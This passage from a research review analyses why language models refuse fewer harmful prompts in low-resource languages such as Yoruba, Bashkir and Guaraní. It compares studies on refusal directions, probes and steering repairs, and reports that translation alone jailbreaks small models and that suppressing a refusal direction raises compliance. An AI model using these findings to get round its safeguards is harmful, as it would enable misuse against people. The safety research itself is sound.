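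On this view, the differences between languages arise because the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts overlap more outside English, even though models use much the same refusal direction in every language. Some harmful prompts fall between the two clusters and activate the refusal direction only weakly, so the model answers them.

### A shared refusal direction

The claim about a shared mechanism rests on two kinds of evidence. Wang and colleagues compared the refusal direction from each language with the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts in every other language, across all layers and template tokens. The cosine similarity was consistently high around the layers the directions came from, which means the directions are roughly parallel. It peaked near layer 12 in Llama, layers 15 to 19 in Qwen and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma.

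The team also altered the hidden states while the models were running. Suppressing the English direction made the models far more likely to comply with harmful prompts in the other languages, and suppressing directions from German, Chinese and Thai had the same effect. Strengthening a direction reduced compliance to almost nothing in most languages. Compliance fell less in Yoruba, where Gemma still complied with 28% of the prompts, about half its original rate, after the team strengthened the English direction.

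These results count against a simpler explanation of the jailbreaks, that a model learns a separate way of refusing in each language and learns none for languages left out of safety training. If Korean refusals had their own mechanism, suppressing a direction derived from English would have left them mostly intact.

The evidence is more mixed for Yoruba. The English direction influences refusals in Yoruba, but directions computed from Yoruba prompts had little effect on refusals in most other languages. The exception was Gemma, which refuses more often in Yoruba than the other two models do. The paper's title therefore claims universality only "across safety-aligned languages".

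### Overlapping clusters

To show that the harmful and harmless clusters overlap more outside English, Wang and colleagues plotted the hidden states on two PCA directions and calculated silhouette scores at the layer that gave the refusal direction.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Yoruba | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.218 | 0.241 | 0.317 | 0.227 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.389 | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.288 | 0.196 |
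| Gemma-2-9B | 0.306 | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.230 | 0.283 |

English has the highest score in every model. Gemma fits the explanation best, because its scores fall and its compliance rises in the same order: English, German, Chinese, Thai, Yoruba. But its German, Chinese and Thai scores are within about 0.01 of one another, so their order may not mean much.

Llama fits this view less well. Its silhouette score for German is less than half its score for English, but it complied with only 3.5% of harmful prompts in German. A model can evidently lose much of its separation, at least as measured by the silhouette score, and still refuse nearly all harmful prompts. Yoruba scores higher than German in both Llama and Qwen, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Yoruba's unusually compact clusters. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, from the 2026 ICML conference, also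 attributes jailbreaks to weak separation and reports a strong correlation between separation and attack success, using a different measure of separation.

In the plots, harmful prompts that a model had answered always lay between the refused harmful prompts and the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues infer that the model had difficulty classifying these prompts. They shifted the hidden states of answered prompts towards those of refused prompts in six languages, not including Yoruba, and the models then refused at least 75% of them in every case. A hidden state's position between the groups therefore affects whether the model answers.

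It is less clear that this intermediate position reflects uncertainty about harm. The team chose the layer and token because a direction there controls refusal, so refused prompts should lie further along it than answered ones, whatever the reason the model refuses or answers. In Zhao and colleagues' English tests, harmful prompts that the model answered resembled harmless ones at the last template token but not at the end of the instruction. The intermediate position could therefore come from a model that detected the harm but still answered, as well as from weak separation.

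### Languages with less training text

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the analysis on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, and tested three low-resource languages besides Yoruba: Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. One widely used scale ranks languages from 0 to 5 by the data and tools available for them. It puts Tajik and Bashkir in class 1, Yoruba in class 2, and Belarusian and Thai in class 3.

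| Language | Compliance (%) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 0.065 |

These are the most favourable results for the weak-separation view. Compliance rises as the silhouette score falls, except that Bashkir and Tajik are in reverse order, and the differences are much larger than those between languages in Gemma. Yoruba no longer stands out, because its score is far below that of English and about half that of Belarusian.

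The same study weakens the claim that the directions are parallel. At layer 30, the layer Ivanova used, only the Belarusian direction was close to the English one. The cosine similarity between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01, so they were nearly perpendicular. The Bashkir direction came closest to the English one in later layers, around 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction in earlier ones, around 20 to 25. The Bashkir and Tajik directions also did not reliably control refusals, even in their own languages.

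Oppong and colleagues found much the same in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using prompts that native speakers had corrected. At layer 16 of Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5, they compared the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each language with the same difference in English. The cosine similarities were all between −0.15 and 0.15, except for Swahili in Llama.

Wang and colleagues' argument can be revised to fit this evidence. Ivanova found that strengthening the English refusal direction cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the model can still refuse in these languages. It may comply because harmful prompts in Bashkir or Tajik hardly move its hidden states along that direction. In that case, the model uses the same refusal mechanism as in English but represents harmful requests differently.

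Such a result would no longer show that harmful and harmless prompts overlap, because they could be far apart along another direction. The low silhouette scores suggest that they are not far apart, but variation unrelated to harm can also lower those scores. Strengthening the English direction does not settle whether the prompts overlap either, because it can make a model refuse harmless prompts as well.

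The directions for Bashkir and Tajik may also be poor estimates. The model answers 92% of harmful prompts in Tajik, so Wang and colleagues' filter leaves few of them to average. Ivanova describes the resulting directions as weak or noisy.

Poor translation could explain some of the correlation, since garbled prompts would lower both separation and refusals. In Wang and colleagues' back-translation check, Yoruba scored 72 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the original, while the other ten languages they scored ranged from 82 to 91. Ivanova checked her translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir, which has the lowest silhouette score.

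### The layer where refusal begins

Wang and colleagues warn that the shared direction may not extend to languages with extremely little training data, and the later results for Bashkir, Tajik and the African languages support this. They recommend increasing the separation between harmful and harmless prompts as a defence but did not test it.

They also note that they examined only the layer where refusal is triggered. Overlapping clusters there show that the signal for refusing is weak but don't explain why. Aziz and colleagues argue that models detect the harm in low-resource languages but fail to turn that detection into a refusal.

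## The view that harmfulness is registered but does not trigger refusal

According to Aziz and colleagues, low-resource languages resemble Language A in the made-up example. The hidden states still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but harmful prompts score lower on the harmfulness direction than in English, often too low for the model to refuse.

### Refusal rates in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues sorted 23 languages into three tiers by their share of Common Crawl, using Deng and colleagues' cut-offs. The high-resource tier has ten languages, including English, Polish and Japanese, and the medium-resource tier has seven, including Korean, Hindi and Persian. The six low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Three models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9%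 in low-resource languages. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Prompts | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless | 0.9 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmful | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Harmless | 1.7 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
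| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless | 0.6 | 1.1 | 5.9 |

Gemma's refusal rate for harmful prompts barely changes until the lowest tier, while Qwen and Llama already refuse noticeably fewer of them in the middle tier. All three models refuse more harmless prompts in low-resource languages. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its answers show no sign that it can tell them apart.

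GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response was a refusal, and the drop between the top two tiers depends partly on the choice of judge. When Aziz and colleagues judged the responses again with PolyGuard, a multilingual safety classifier, Llama's refusal rate for harmful prompts rose by 45 points in Korean and 38 in Japanese. PolyGuard doesn't support the low-resource languages. Another classifier, Qwen3Guard, supports four of them, and switching to it changed each model's average refusal rate for harmful prompts in those four by less than four points. The large drop in the lowest tier therefore doesn't seem to depend on the judge. Human annotators checked 600 of the low-resource responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 92.5%. Most disagreements were over responses that only GPT-4o-mini had counted as refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower.

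### Harmfulness scores

The main evidence that the models register harm is that the direction computed from high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages. No low-resource prompts were used to compute that direction, so whatever distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in English must also do so, at least in part, in many other languages.

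With an AUROC of 0.85, the scores of harmful and harmless prompts still overlap a good deal. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the two averages are about 1.5 standard deviations apart, compared with 4 in the made-up English example. With the threshold halfway between the averages, the model would refuse 77% of harmful prompts and 23% of harmless ones. That would be a big improvement on Qwen's behaviour in Amharic, but much worse than any of the three models does in English. Balani and Panda also argue that the harmless test prompts are too easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, which would inflate the AUROCs.

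In all three models, harmful prompts score lower in lower-resource tiers. Aziz and colleagues conclude that many of these prompts score too low for the model to refuse them. They tested this by adding the direction to the hidden states at various strengths. This increased refusals of harmful prompts, although the best strength differed between models and tiers.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that adding a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless instructions, so more refusals alone don't show that the model had recognised the harm. The intervention supports the account only if it increases refusals of harmful prompts much more than refusals of harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues therefore measure selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless prompts, in percentage points.

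### Repairing refusals with a new threshold

If the scores have only shifted, moving a threshold should restore refusals without retraining. Aziz and colleagues built such a repair in three steps.

First, they trained a logistic regression to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, using ten dimensions derived from the hidden states. The training data consisted of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in each of the ten high-resource languages. Next, they set the classifier's threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. Finally, they changed the hidden states while the model was generating its answer. If h is the hidden state, v the harmfulness direction scaled to length 1, g the classifier's score and τ the threshold, then

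if g > τ, h becomes h + λv

if g ≤ τ, h becomes h − (h · v)v

The first rule raises the harmfulness score of any prompt that the classifier labels harmful. The second removes the direction from the hidden state of every other prompt, which sets its score to zero. The strength λ is the upper quartile of the harmful scores minus the lower quartile of the harmless scores, both taken from the high-resource languages.

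In the made-up example, the upper quartile for harmful English prompts is 11.35 and the lower quartile for harmless ones is 0.65, so λ is 10.7. Adding λ raises the score of an average harmful prompt in Language A from 5 to 15.7, above the refusal threshold of 6. But if the classifier mislabels an average harmless prompt, its score rises from −1 to 9.7, and the model refuses it too. With such a large λ, whether the repaired model refuses only harmful prompts depends mostly on the classifier. The repair therefore tests whether a classifier can find harm in the hidden states and whether the direction can produce a refusal, but not whether the unmodified model uses the same information.

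Aziz and colleagues compared their method with two existing ones. CAST adds a refusal vector to the hidden state when that state is similar enough to a condition vector. AdaSteer steers along a rejection direction and a harmfulness direction, with strengths that depend on the prompt. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models and six low-resource languages. "Matched data" means the high-resource training prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language.

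| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| Aziz and colleagues, high-resource data only | 54.5 | 10.1 | 44.4 |
| Aziz and colleagues, matched data | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| CAST, original data | 60.3 | 29.5 | 30.9 |
| CAST, matched data | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, original data | 60.9 | 31.5 | 29.4 |
| AdaSteer, matched data | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |

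With matched data, the repair has a selectivity of 54.5, compared with 34.0 for the unmodified models, 33.6 for CAST and 6.8 for AdaSteer. CAST therefore brought no improvement, and AdaSteer made the models worse. AdaSteer did much better with its original data, which suggests that its low score is partly due to how Aziz and colleagues adapted it. The repair's gain over the unmodified models, about 20 points, is a fairer measure of what it achieves. Half of that gain needed no examples in the target language.

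The repair also increased refusals of harmful prompts from IndoSafety, a benchmark in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers wrote or edited the prompts, and those in the last three languages began as Google Translate output. The unmodified models refused only 6% to 16% of these prompts. With the repair, Gemma refused 89%, Qwen 68% and Llama 60%. IndoSafety has no matching harmless prompts, so these figures don't show whether the repair also made the models refuse harmless requests.

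Aziz and colleagues report that the models kept their general ability, because accuracy on translated multiple-choice questions in four of the languages changed by less than a percentage point on average. This test could hardly have detected a loss, because the models were already scoring close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Before the repair, Qwen scored 26% to 28% and Gemma 23% to 29%.

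### Failures after the repair

Llama got worse when the classifier used only high-resource data. Its average selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0, and its refusal rate for harmful prompts in Khmer fell from 44.8% to 25.3%. This is probably because of the second rule. When the classifier misses a harmful prompt, the repair removes the direction that might have led to a refusal. Resetting the threshold with target-language examples raised Llama's selectivity to 41.5, which supports the idea that the scores had shifted but also means a threshold from high-resource languages doesn't work everywhere.

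The next table divides the harmful low-resource prompts by whether the classifier labelled them harmful and whether the model refused. The figures are percentages of all harmful prompts, measured after the repair with matched data.

| Model | Labelled harmful, refused | Labelled harmful, not refused | Missed, refused | Missed, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 8.6 |
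| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2 | 25.3 | 3.4 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 26.2 | 6.3 | 25.9 |

Gemma's results fit this view very well. When the classifier labelled a harmful prompt correctly and the repair added the direction, Gemma refused 99% of the time, compared with 70% for Qwen and 61% for Llama. Qwen still failed to refuse 1,281 harmful prompts. For 67.8% of them, the classifier had labelled the prompt harmful and the repair had added the direction. In Amharic, the classifier caught 84% of the harmful prompts, but Qwen refused only 32%.

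Low scores can't be the only obstacle to refusal in these cases, because the repair had already raised them. Ivanova found a similar limit in Qwen2.5-14B, where adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to about 1% in Belarusian but only roughly halved it in Bashkir and Tajik. Something in the later layers may stop the model from refusing in these languages. Or Qwen may write Amharic too poorly to produce a recognisable refusal. Aziz and colleagues told their judge to count garbled or irrelevant responses as non-refusals unless they clearly declined the request, so some of the remaining failures may contain nothing harmful.

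Yoruba is an outlier because Qwen refused almost half of the harmless prompts even after the repair. Unmodified Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones. The repair clearly increased selectivity, with refusal rates of 87.2% and 48.6%. Harmless prompts were still refused so often possibly because many of the refusals are replies in which Qwen writes that it can't understand the question or can't help, which would occur for both kinds of prompt. Without Yoruba, average selectivity after the repair is 56.9 instead of 54.5.

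Poor comprehension also complicates the other results. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of requests in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. If a model doesn't understand a prompt, its failure to refuse isn't good evidence that it registered the harm and ignored it. The AUROC could still be high, because a few familiar words may be enough to raise a prompt's harmfulness score even if the model doesn't understand the full request.

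### A narrower claim

Aziz and colleagues published their paper in May 2026 and revised it in October. In the first abstract, they claimed that the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages "nearly as well" as in high-resource ones. In the revised abstract, they dropped this comparison and claimed only that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain many of the failures.

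The revised claim fits the evidence better. Hidden states can contain some information about harm but less than in English, in which case lower separation and shifted scores would both contribute to the failures. Llama's results suggest that both do, because the classifier missed about a third of the harmful prompts even with a threshold set for each language. The title still makes the stronger claim, as does the revised conclusion, which states that low-resource safety failures "are not failures to represent harmfulness".

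### Shared meaning in the middle layers

In *LASA* (ACL 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues start from a similar diagnosis but use it to train models. They argue that a model represents meaning in much the same way across languages, while safety training mostly teaches it to refuse in the languages of the training data. If so, safety training should generalise better when it uses the layer where these representations are most alike across languages.

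To find that layer, Yang and colleagues ran the same queries through a model in several languages and calculated two silhouette scores at each layer. One treats all the prompts in a language as a group. The other treats all the translations of a query as a group, so that a request for bomb-making instructions in English, Swahili and Bengali forms one cluster. They then chose the layer where the difference is largest:

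shared-meaning layer = the layer that maximises S(query) − S(language)

In Llama-3.1-8B's early and late layers, the hidden states cluster by language. In the middle, harmful prompts in English and Swahili form one cluster and harmless prompts in both languages form another. The layer where this happens, called the semantic bottleneck, is layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. In all seven models studied, it lies between 44% and 68% of the way through the network.

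The method, Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment (LASA), has two training stages. Yang and colleagues first freeze the model and train a small neural network to classify prompts as harmful or harmless from the hidden states at this layer. They then fine-tune the model to use the classifier's output. When the classifier detects harm, the system inserts a sentence before the response, stating that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. The safety training uses only English, Chinese and Korean, so Swahili and Bengali can be used to test whether it generalises.

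Yang and colleagues compared LASA with several standard training methods that use the same three languages. One of them, KTO, trains a model on responses labelled desirable or undesirable. LASA uses a version of KTO in its second stage. The table gives the percentage of MultiJail prompts that led to an unsafe answer.

| Model | Language | Before training | KTO | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Swahili | 46 | 19 | 8 |
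| Llama-3.1-8B | Bengali | 39 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Swahili | 56 | 57 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bengali | 27 | 11 | 5 |

LASA's advantage over KTO is clearest for Qwen in Swahili, where LASA cut unsafe answers by more than three quarters. KTO made almost no difference in Swahili, even though it reduced unsafe answers to 1% or less in the three training languages. But LASA didn't always do better. On a translated version of HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, Llama gave unsafe answers to 17% of the Bengali prompts with LASA and 15% with KTO.

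The choice of layer also mattered. Llama's average rate of unsafe answers across ten languages and both benchmarks was 2.8% with the classifier at the shared-meaning layer and 8.0% with it at the final layer, which is worse than the 4.4% for KTO alone. This is good evidence that the middle layers contain information about harm that transfers between languages, and that less of it is usable near the output.

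Yang and colleagues do not report how often the trained models refused harmless prompts, so some of the improvement could come from refusing too much. The models' scores on general benchmarks held up, which makes indiscriminate refusal unlikely, but those benchmarks don't include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The Swahili figures are also less certain than the others. In a manual check of 200 of Llama's answers in ten languages, the automatic judge was right 96.5% of the time overall but only 80% in Swahili.

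LASA also depends on how well the model knows the language. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless Swahili prompts more accurately in models that did better on general-knowledge questions in Swahili, though the gains shrank among the highest-scoring models. When a model understands little of a language, its middle layers contain less information about harm for the classifier to use.

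### From detection to refusal

Even if the middle layers contain a shared signal of harm, that signal must affect the answer to trigger a refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) traces this process in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. The study used 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmless counterpart, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The pairing makes it harder to separate the two groups by topic alone.

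At layer 11 of 19, a probe could identify a prompt's language only 40% of the time, compared with more than 95% in the first and last layers tested. The harmfulness directions at this layer were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and each Indian language. But the English direction was about one and a half times as long as the others, so harmful and harmless prompts were further apart on average in English. A probe for harm was also about seven percentage points more accurate in English.

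Kompella and Mahajan then compared prompts the model had refused with prompts it had answered. The direction between these two groups was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction, and the difference was largest in the final layers. This matches Zhao and colleagues' results in English.

The effect of adding the harmfulness direction once, at layer 10, faded within about two layers. Adding the direction at every step of the response made the model refuse 65% of the harmful prompts that it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful prompts. This selective effect is better evidence of a link between detected harm and refusal than an increase in refusals alone would be.

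The study also suggests why detecting harm might not lead to refusal in some languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many small networks, or experts, and send each token to a few of them. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use correlated most strongly with harm. English shared five to seven of them with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two in the final layer. The model may therefore detect harm in a shared way across languages but use different experts in each language to refuse. A similar problem in the later layers could explain why Qwen2.5-7B often fails to refuse in Amharic after the repair, although it doesn't have separate experts.

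These results don't apply directly to low-resource languages. Sarvam's developers built the model for Indian languages, so it has probably learned them far better than Qwen or Llama has learned Amharic or Yoruba.

### Steering refusal in four African languages

Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tested whether an English direction could restore refusals in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. Igala is spoken by more than two million people in north-central Nigeria. The method computes the direction v from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts and changes each hidden state at one layer:

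h′ = h + max(0, α − h · v)v

If a prompt's score along v is below α, the method raises it to α; otherwise it leaves the hidden state unchanged. Unlike the repair by Aziz and colleagues, it has no classifier to decide which prompts to change. With α set to 10 in the made-up example, the average harmful prompt in Language A would move from 5 to 10, and the average harmless one from −1 to 10. All prompts that start below α end up with the same score, so any remaining selectivity must come from other parts of the hidden state.

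The table gives the best reported results for several pairs of model and language. The gain is the increase, in percentage points, in the refusal rate for harmful prompts.

| Model | Language | Gain | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yoruba | 100 | Not measured |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Igala | 100 | Not measured |
| Mistral-7B | Igala | 75 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | Yoruba | 25 | 8 |
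| Qwen2.5-7B | Igala | 49 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yoruba | 35 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hausa | 51 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B | Igala | 81 | 100 |

Llama-3-8B refused every harmless prompt in Igala, so its large gain isn't evidence that it recognised harm. Qwen's results in Hausa are hardly better evidence, since it refused half of the harmless prompts. That rate also contradicts the paper's abstract, which puts harmless refusals on Mistral and Qwen below 8%. Mistral and Qwen seem to have refused much more selectively in Igala.

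But the extra refusals may not be responses to harm. Faruna read 128 of the outputs and found that in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most apparent refusals were expressions of uncertainty about the language. The paper therefore treats the gains for these models as upper bounds.

Faruna also tried steering Llama-3-8B with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many separate features. The refusal rate for harmful prompts rose by 70 points in Igbo, 62 in Igala and 53 in Hausa, but by only 6 in Yoruba. Faruna did not measure how often the model refused harmless prompts under this steering.

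The Arabic results are hard to explain. Steering with the English direction lowered refusals of harmful Arabic prompts by up to 10 points in Qwen, from a starting rate of only 11%, and by 20 points in Llama-3.1-70B. Faruna attributes this to a mismatch between the Arabic and English representations. But by the paper's own measure, the average hidden state for harmful prompts in Llama-3-8B was slightly closer to the English average in Arabic than in Yoruba, and Yoruba prompts did not show the same drop in refusals. Some of the figures for Llama-3-8B are also inconsistent. The paper reports a gain of 21 points in Arabic from a starting rate of 90%, which would put the refusal rate at 111%.

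Llama-3.1-70B gives the strongest results. Its refusal rate for harmful prompts rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in all four African languages, and in the manual check 92% of the refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine. But without a refusal rate for harmless prompts, it is unclear whether the 70B model distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones or refused nearly everything, as Llama-3-8B did.

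## The view that both failures occur, at different resource levels

Ifebi and colleagues argue that both explanations are right, but for different languages. In languages with a moderate amount of training text, a model's hidden states still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the harmful prompts don't score high enough to trigger a refusal. In languages with very little training text, the hidden states no longer distinguish the two. The first group would resemble Language A in the made-up example, and the second Language B.

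### Paired prompts in 18 languages

Ifebi and colleagues presented their benchmark, Minionese, at a 2026 ICML workshop. They started with 385 harmful AdvBench prompts and used GPT-5.4 to write a harmless counterpart to each by replacing only the harmful phrase. For example, a request for a letter inciting violence against a group became a request for a letter encouraging peace and support. Human reviewers checked that both versions had the same structure and length, so a probe can't separate them by format. However, alarming words still appear mostly in the harmful versions.

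The team translated both versions into 17 languages with Google Translate and sorted the 18 languages into four tiers by available training data. The lowest tier includes Zulu, Scottish Gaelic and Guaraní, which Yong and colleagues used against GPT-4 in 2023. Minionese also contains prompts altered in other ways, but the main measurements of hidden states use plain translations.

The study covers Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. Llama complied with about 8% of the translated harmful prompts in tier 1 and almost 80% in tier 4. It complied with 97% to 100% in Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, so it must have complied with only about half in Guaraní and Javanese, the other two tier-4 languages. Qwen averaged about 55% in tier 4, and Aya about 35%. These are small open-weight models, and Marx and Dunaiski found that translation alone was much less effective against commercial models.

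Ifebi and colleagues also report that Aya reached 95% compliance in tier 4, but that figure seems to count combinations of language and attack type instead of prompts. Their claim that behaviour changes sharply between tiers 2 and 3 also seems to be based on these combinations, so it isn't a result about translation alone.

The attack success rates include every response that isn't a refusal. The team translated the responses into English and had WildGuard, an automatic safety classifier, judge them. Before that, they removed incoherent responses, but their filter checked only the language, characters and length, so a fluent but irrelevant answer still counted as compliance.

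### Separation by tier

The table summarises the measurements of hidden states, which the team took at the last template token.

| Tier | Languages | Silhouette score | Probe AUROC | Angle to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French | High | At least 0.85 | 40–65° |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese | High | At least 0.85 | Larger than in tier 1 |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili | Lower | At least 0.85 | Larger than in tier 2 |
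| 4 | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese | Lowest | Near 0.5 in late layers for Yoruba and Zulu | 85–90° |

Silhouette scores start to decline in tier 3. In Guaraní, an indigenous language of Paraguay, they are near zero or negative at every layer of all three models. Harmful Guaraní prompts are therefore about as close to the harmless ones as to each other, even within the harmfulness subspace.

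In tier 3, probes trained within each language still work well, although the silhouette scores have dropped. The probes begin to fail only in tier 4.

The angles to the English subspace also increase from tier to tier. For Yoruba and Zulu in the late layers, an angle near 90° probably just means that there was little for the probes to learn.

### From a missed threshold to a lost signal

A harmful prompt triggers a refusal only if it moves the hidden state away from the harmless average and enough of that movement is along the refusal direction.

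Suppose a harmful prompt moves the hidden state 10 units from where harmless prompts lie, and the model refuses if the component of this movement along the refusal direction exceeds 6 units. If the movement is at 45° to the refusal direction, the component is 10 × cos 45°, or about 7.1 units, and the model refuses. At 60° it is only 5 units, and the model answers. Harmful and harmless prompts are still 10 units apart, so a probe trained in that language would separate them as well as before. If the movement shrinks to 1 unit, the model answers at any angle. If 1 unit is also small compared with the spread of the hidden states, the probe fails too.

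Ifebi and colleagues conclude that tier 3 is like the case with the 60° angle. The probes detect information about harm, but the models still answer many harmful prompts, a pattern the researchers call subthreshold activation. In the lowest-resource languages, the probes fail, and the researchers infer that the signal has collapsed.

A collapsed signal would also limit repairs like the one by Aziz and colleagues, because their classifier would have nothing to detect.

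The team also searched for a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in as many languages as possible. They measured success by the margin, which is the average score of harmful prompts minus the average score of harmless ones. The table compares the English margin along the best direction with the cross-lingual margin.

| Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.7 | 5.3 |
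| Aya-Expanse-8B | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.8 | 0.75 |

In tier 4, the margin was near zero in all three models. The search rewarded large margins in the other 17 languages as well as in English, so this isn't just the result of choosing a direction from English prompts. But the reward was an average, so a direction could score well without separating harmful from harmless prompts in tier 4.

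### Mixed failures

If the cause of the failures differed between tiers, the team's classification should show it. For every language and layer, they labelled the failure "upstream" if the harm signal was too weak, "downstream" if the model represented harm but the refusal signal was suppressed, and "mixed" if both signals were weak. Most failures were mixed in all three models. A few in tier 4 were upstream, and none were downstream.

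Ifebi and colleagues interpret a mixed failure as one in which the model represents harm but the refusal signal is too weak. Under their original definition, however, the harm signal must also be weak. The decline in silhouette scores from tier 3 onwards also suggests that both signals weaken gradually, with the harm signal weakest in tier 4, which does not fit neatly with one failure in the middle tiers and another at the bottom.

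The labels also depend on a refusal threshold of 0.95, which may not mean the same thing in every model because the models' scores are on different scales. The threshold is about a tenth of the English margin in Qwen but a third of it in Llama. Ifebi and colleagues do not show that any of the models starts to refuse at this value.

Another result is harder to reconcile with the threshold account. If a stronger harm signal makes refusal more likely, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. Across languages, the correlation between the two was 0.53 in Qwen, but −0.79 in Aya and −0.68 in Llama. The measurements may partly explain the negative correlations. The team took the harm signal from the last token of the instruction, which differs between languages, so the signal's strength may not be comparable across them.

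The evidence that harm signals don't align with the refusal direction is also partly indirect. The angles in the table compare each language's harmfulness subspace with the English one, not with the refusal direction. The same study finds that harm and refusal are represented distinctly in the hidden states, so the angle to one doesn't determine the angle to the other.

### Swahili

Swahili differs from the other tier 3 languages. Its silhouette scores are much lower than those of Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi in all three models. Qwen complied with 96% of harmful Swahili prompts and Aya with 95%, both far above the models' averages for tier 4.

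Some of this is due to how the team sorted the languages. Deng et al. and Aziz et al. both put Swahili in their lowest tier, while Aziz et al. class Hindi as medium-resource. Moving Swahili to tier 4 would make tier 3 more uniform, but it would also put a language with a working probe in the tier where the harm signal has supposedly collapsed.

Ifebi and colleagues suggest that fluency and safety can develop separately, so a model may learn enough Swahili to answer a harmful request without learning to refuse it. This would explain why safety can be worse in Swahili than in languages with less training text. A model that barely understands Guaraní may give confused replies, and a classifier would count some of these as refusals. Refusal rates for harmless prompts would help test this, but the study doesn't report them.

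Swahili also weakens the argument about tier 4. Its margin along the best shared direction is near zero in all three models, as in tier 4, but probes trained on Swahili separate harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85. The near-zero margins for Scottish Gaelic and Javanese therefore don't show that the harm signal is absent, since it could lie along another direction, as it does in Swahili.

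### How strong the evidence for a collapse is

The best evidence for a lost signal comes from the late-layer probes for Yoruba and Zulu. Aziz and colleagues found an AUROC well above 0.5 for Yoruba in every model at earlier layers, including layer 10 of 32 in Llama. The two studies used different harmless prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the signal may be present in the middle of the network and fade before the output. That would conflict with Ifebi and colleagues' view that the quality of the representation is set when the model encodes the prompt.

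Llama complied with every harmful prompt in Yoruba. If Zhao and colleagues are right that the last template token mainly encodes refusal, another possible explanation is that harmful and harmless prompts look alike at that token because the model was about to answer both.

Translation errors are a particular problem for paired prompts. Each pair differs in only one phrase, so if Google Translate garbles that phrase, the harmful and harmless versions may mean the same thing. No model could then separate them. Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge that translation quality varies but report no check for individual languages. Translation errors could account for some of the overlap in Guaraní.

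Cross-validation may add to the problem if it puts the two prompts in a pair into different folds. The probe then trains on a prompt nearly identical to one in the test set but with the opposite label. When the harm signal is weak, this resemblance can pull the prediction towards the wrong label and lower the AUROC.

### LoDNA and the English direction

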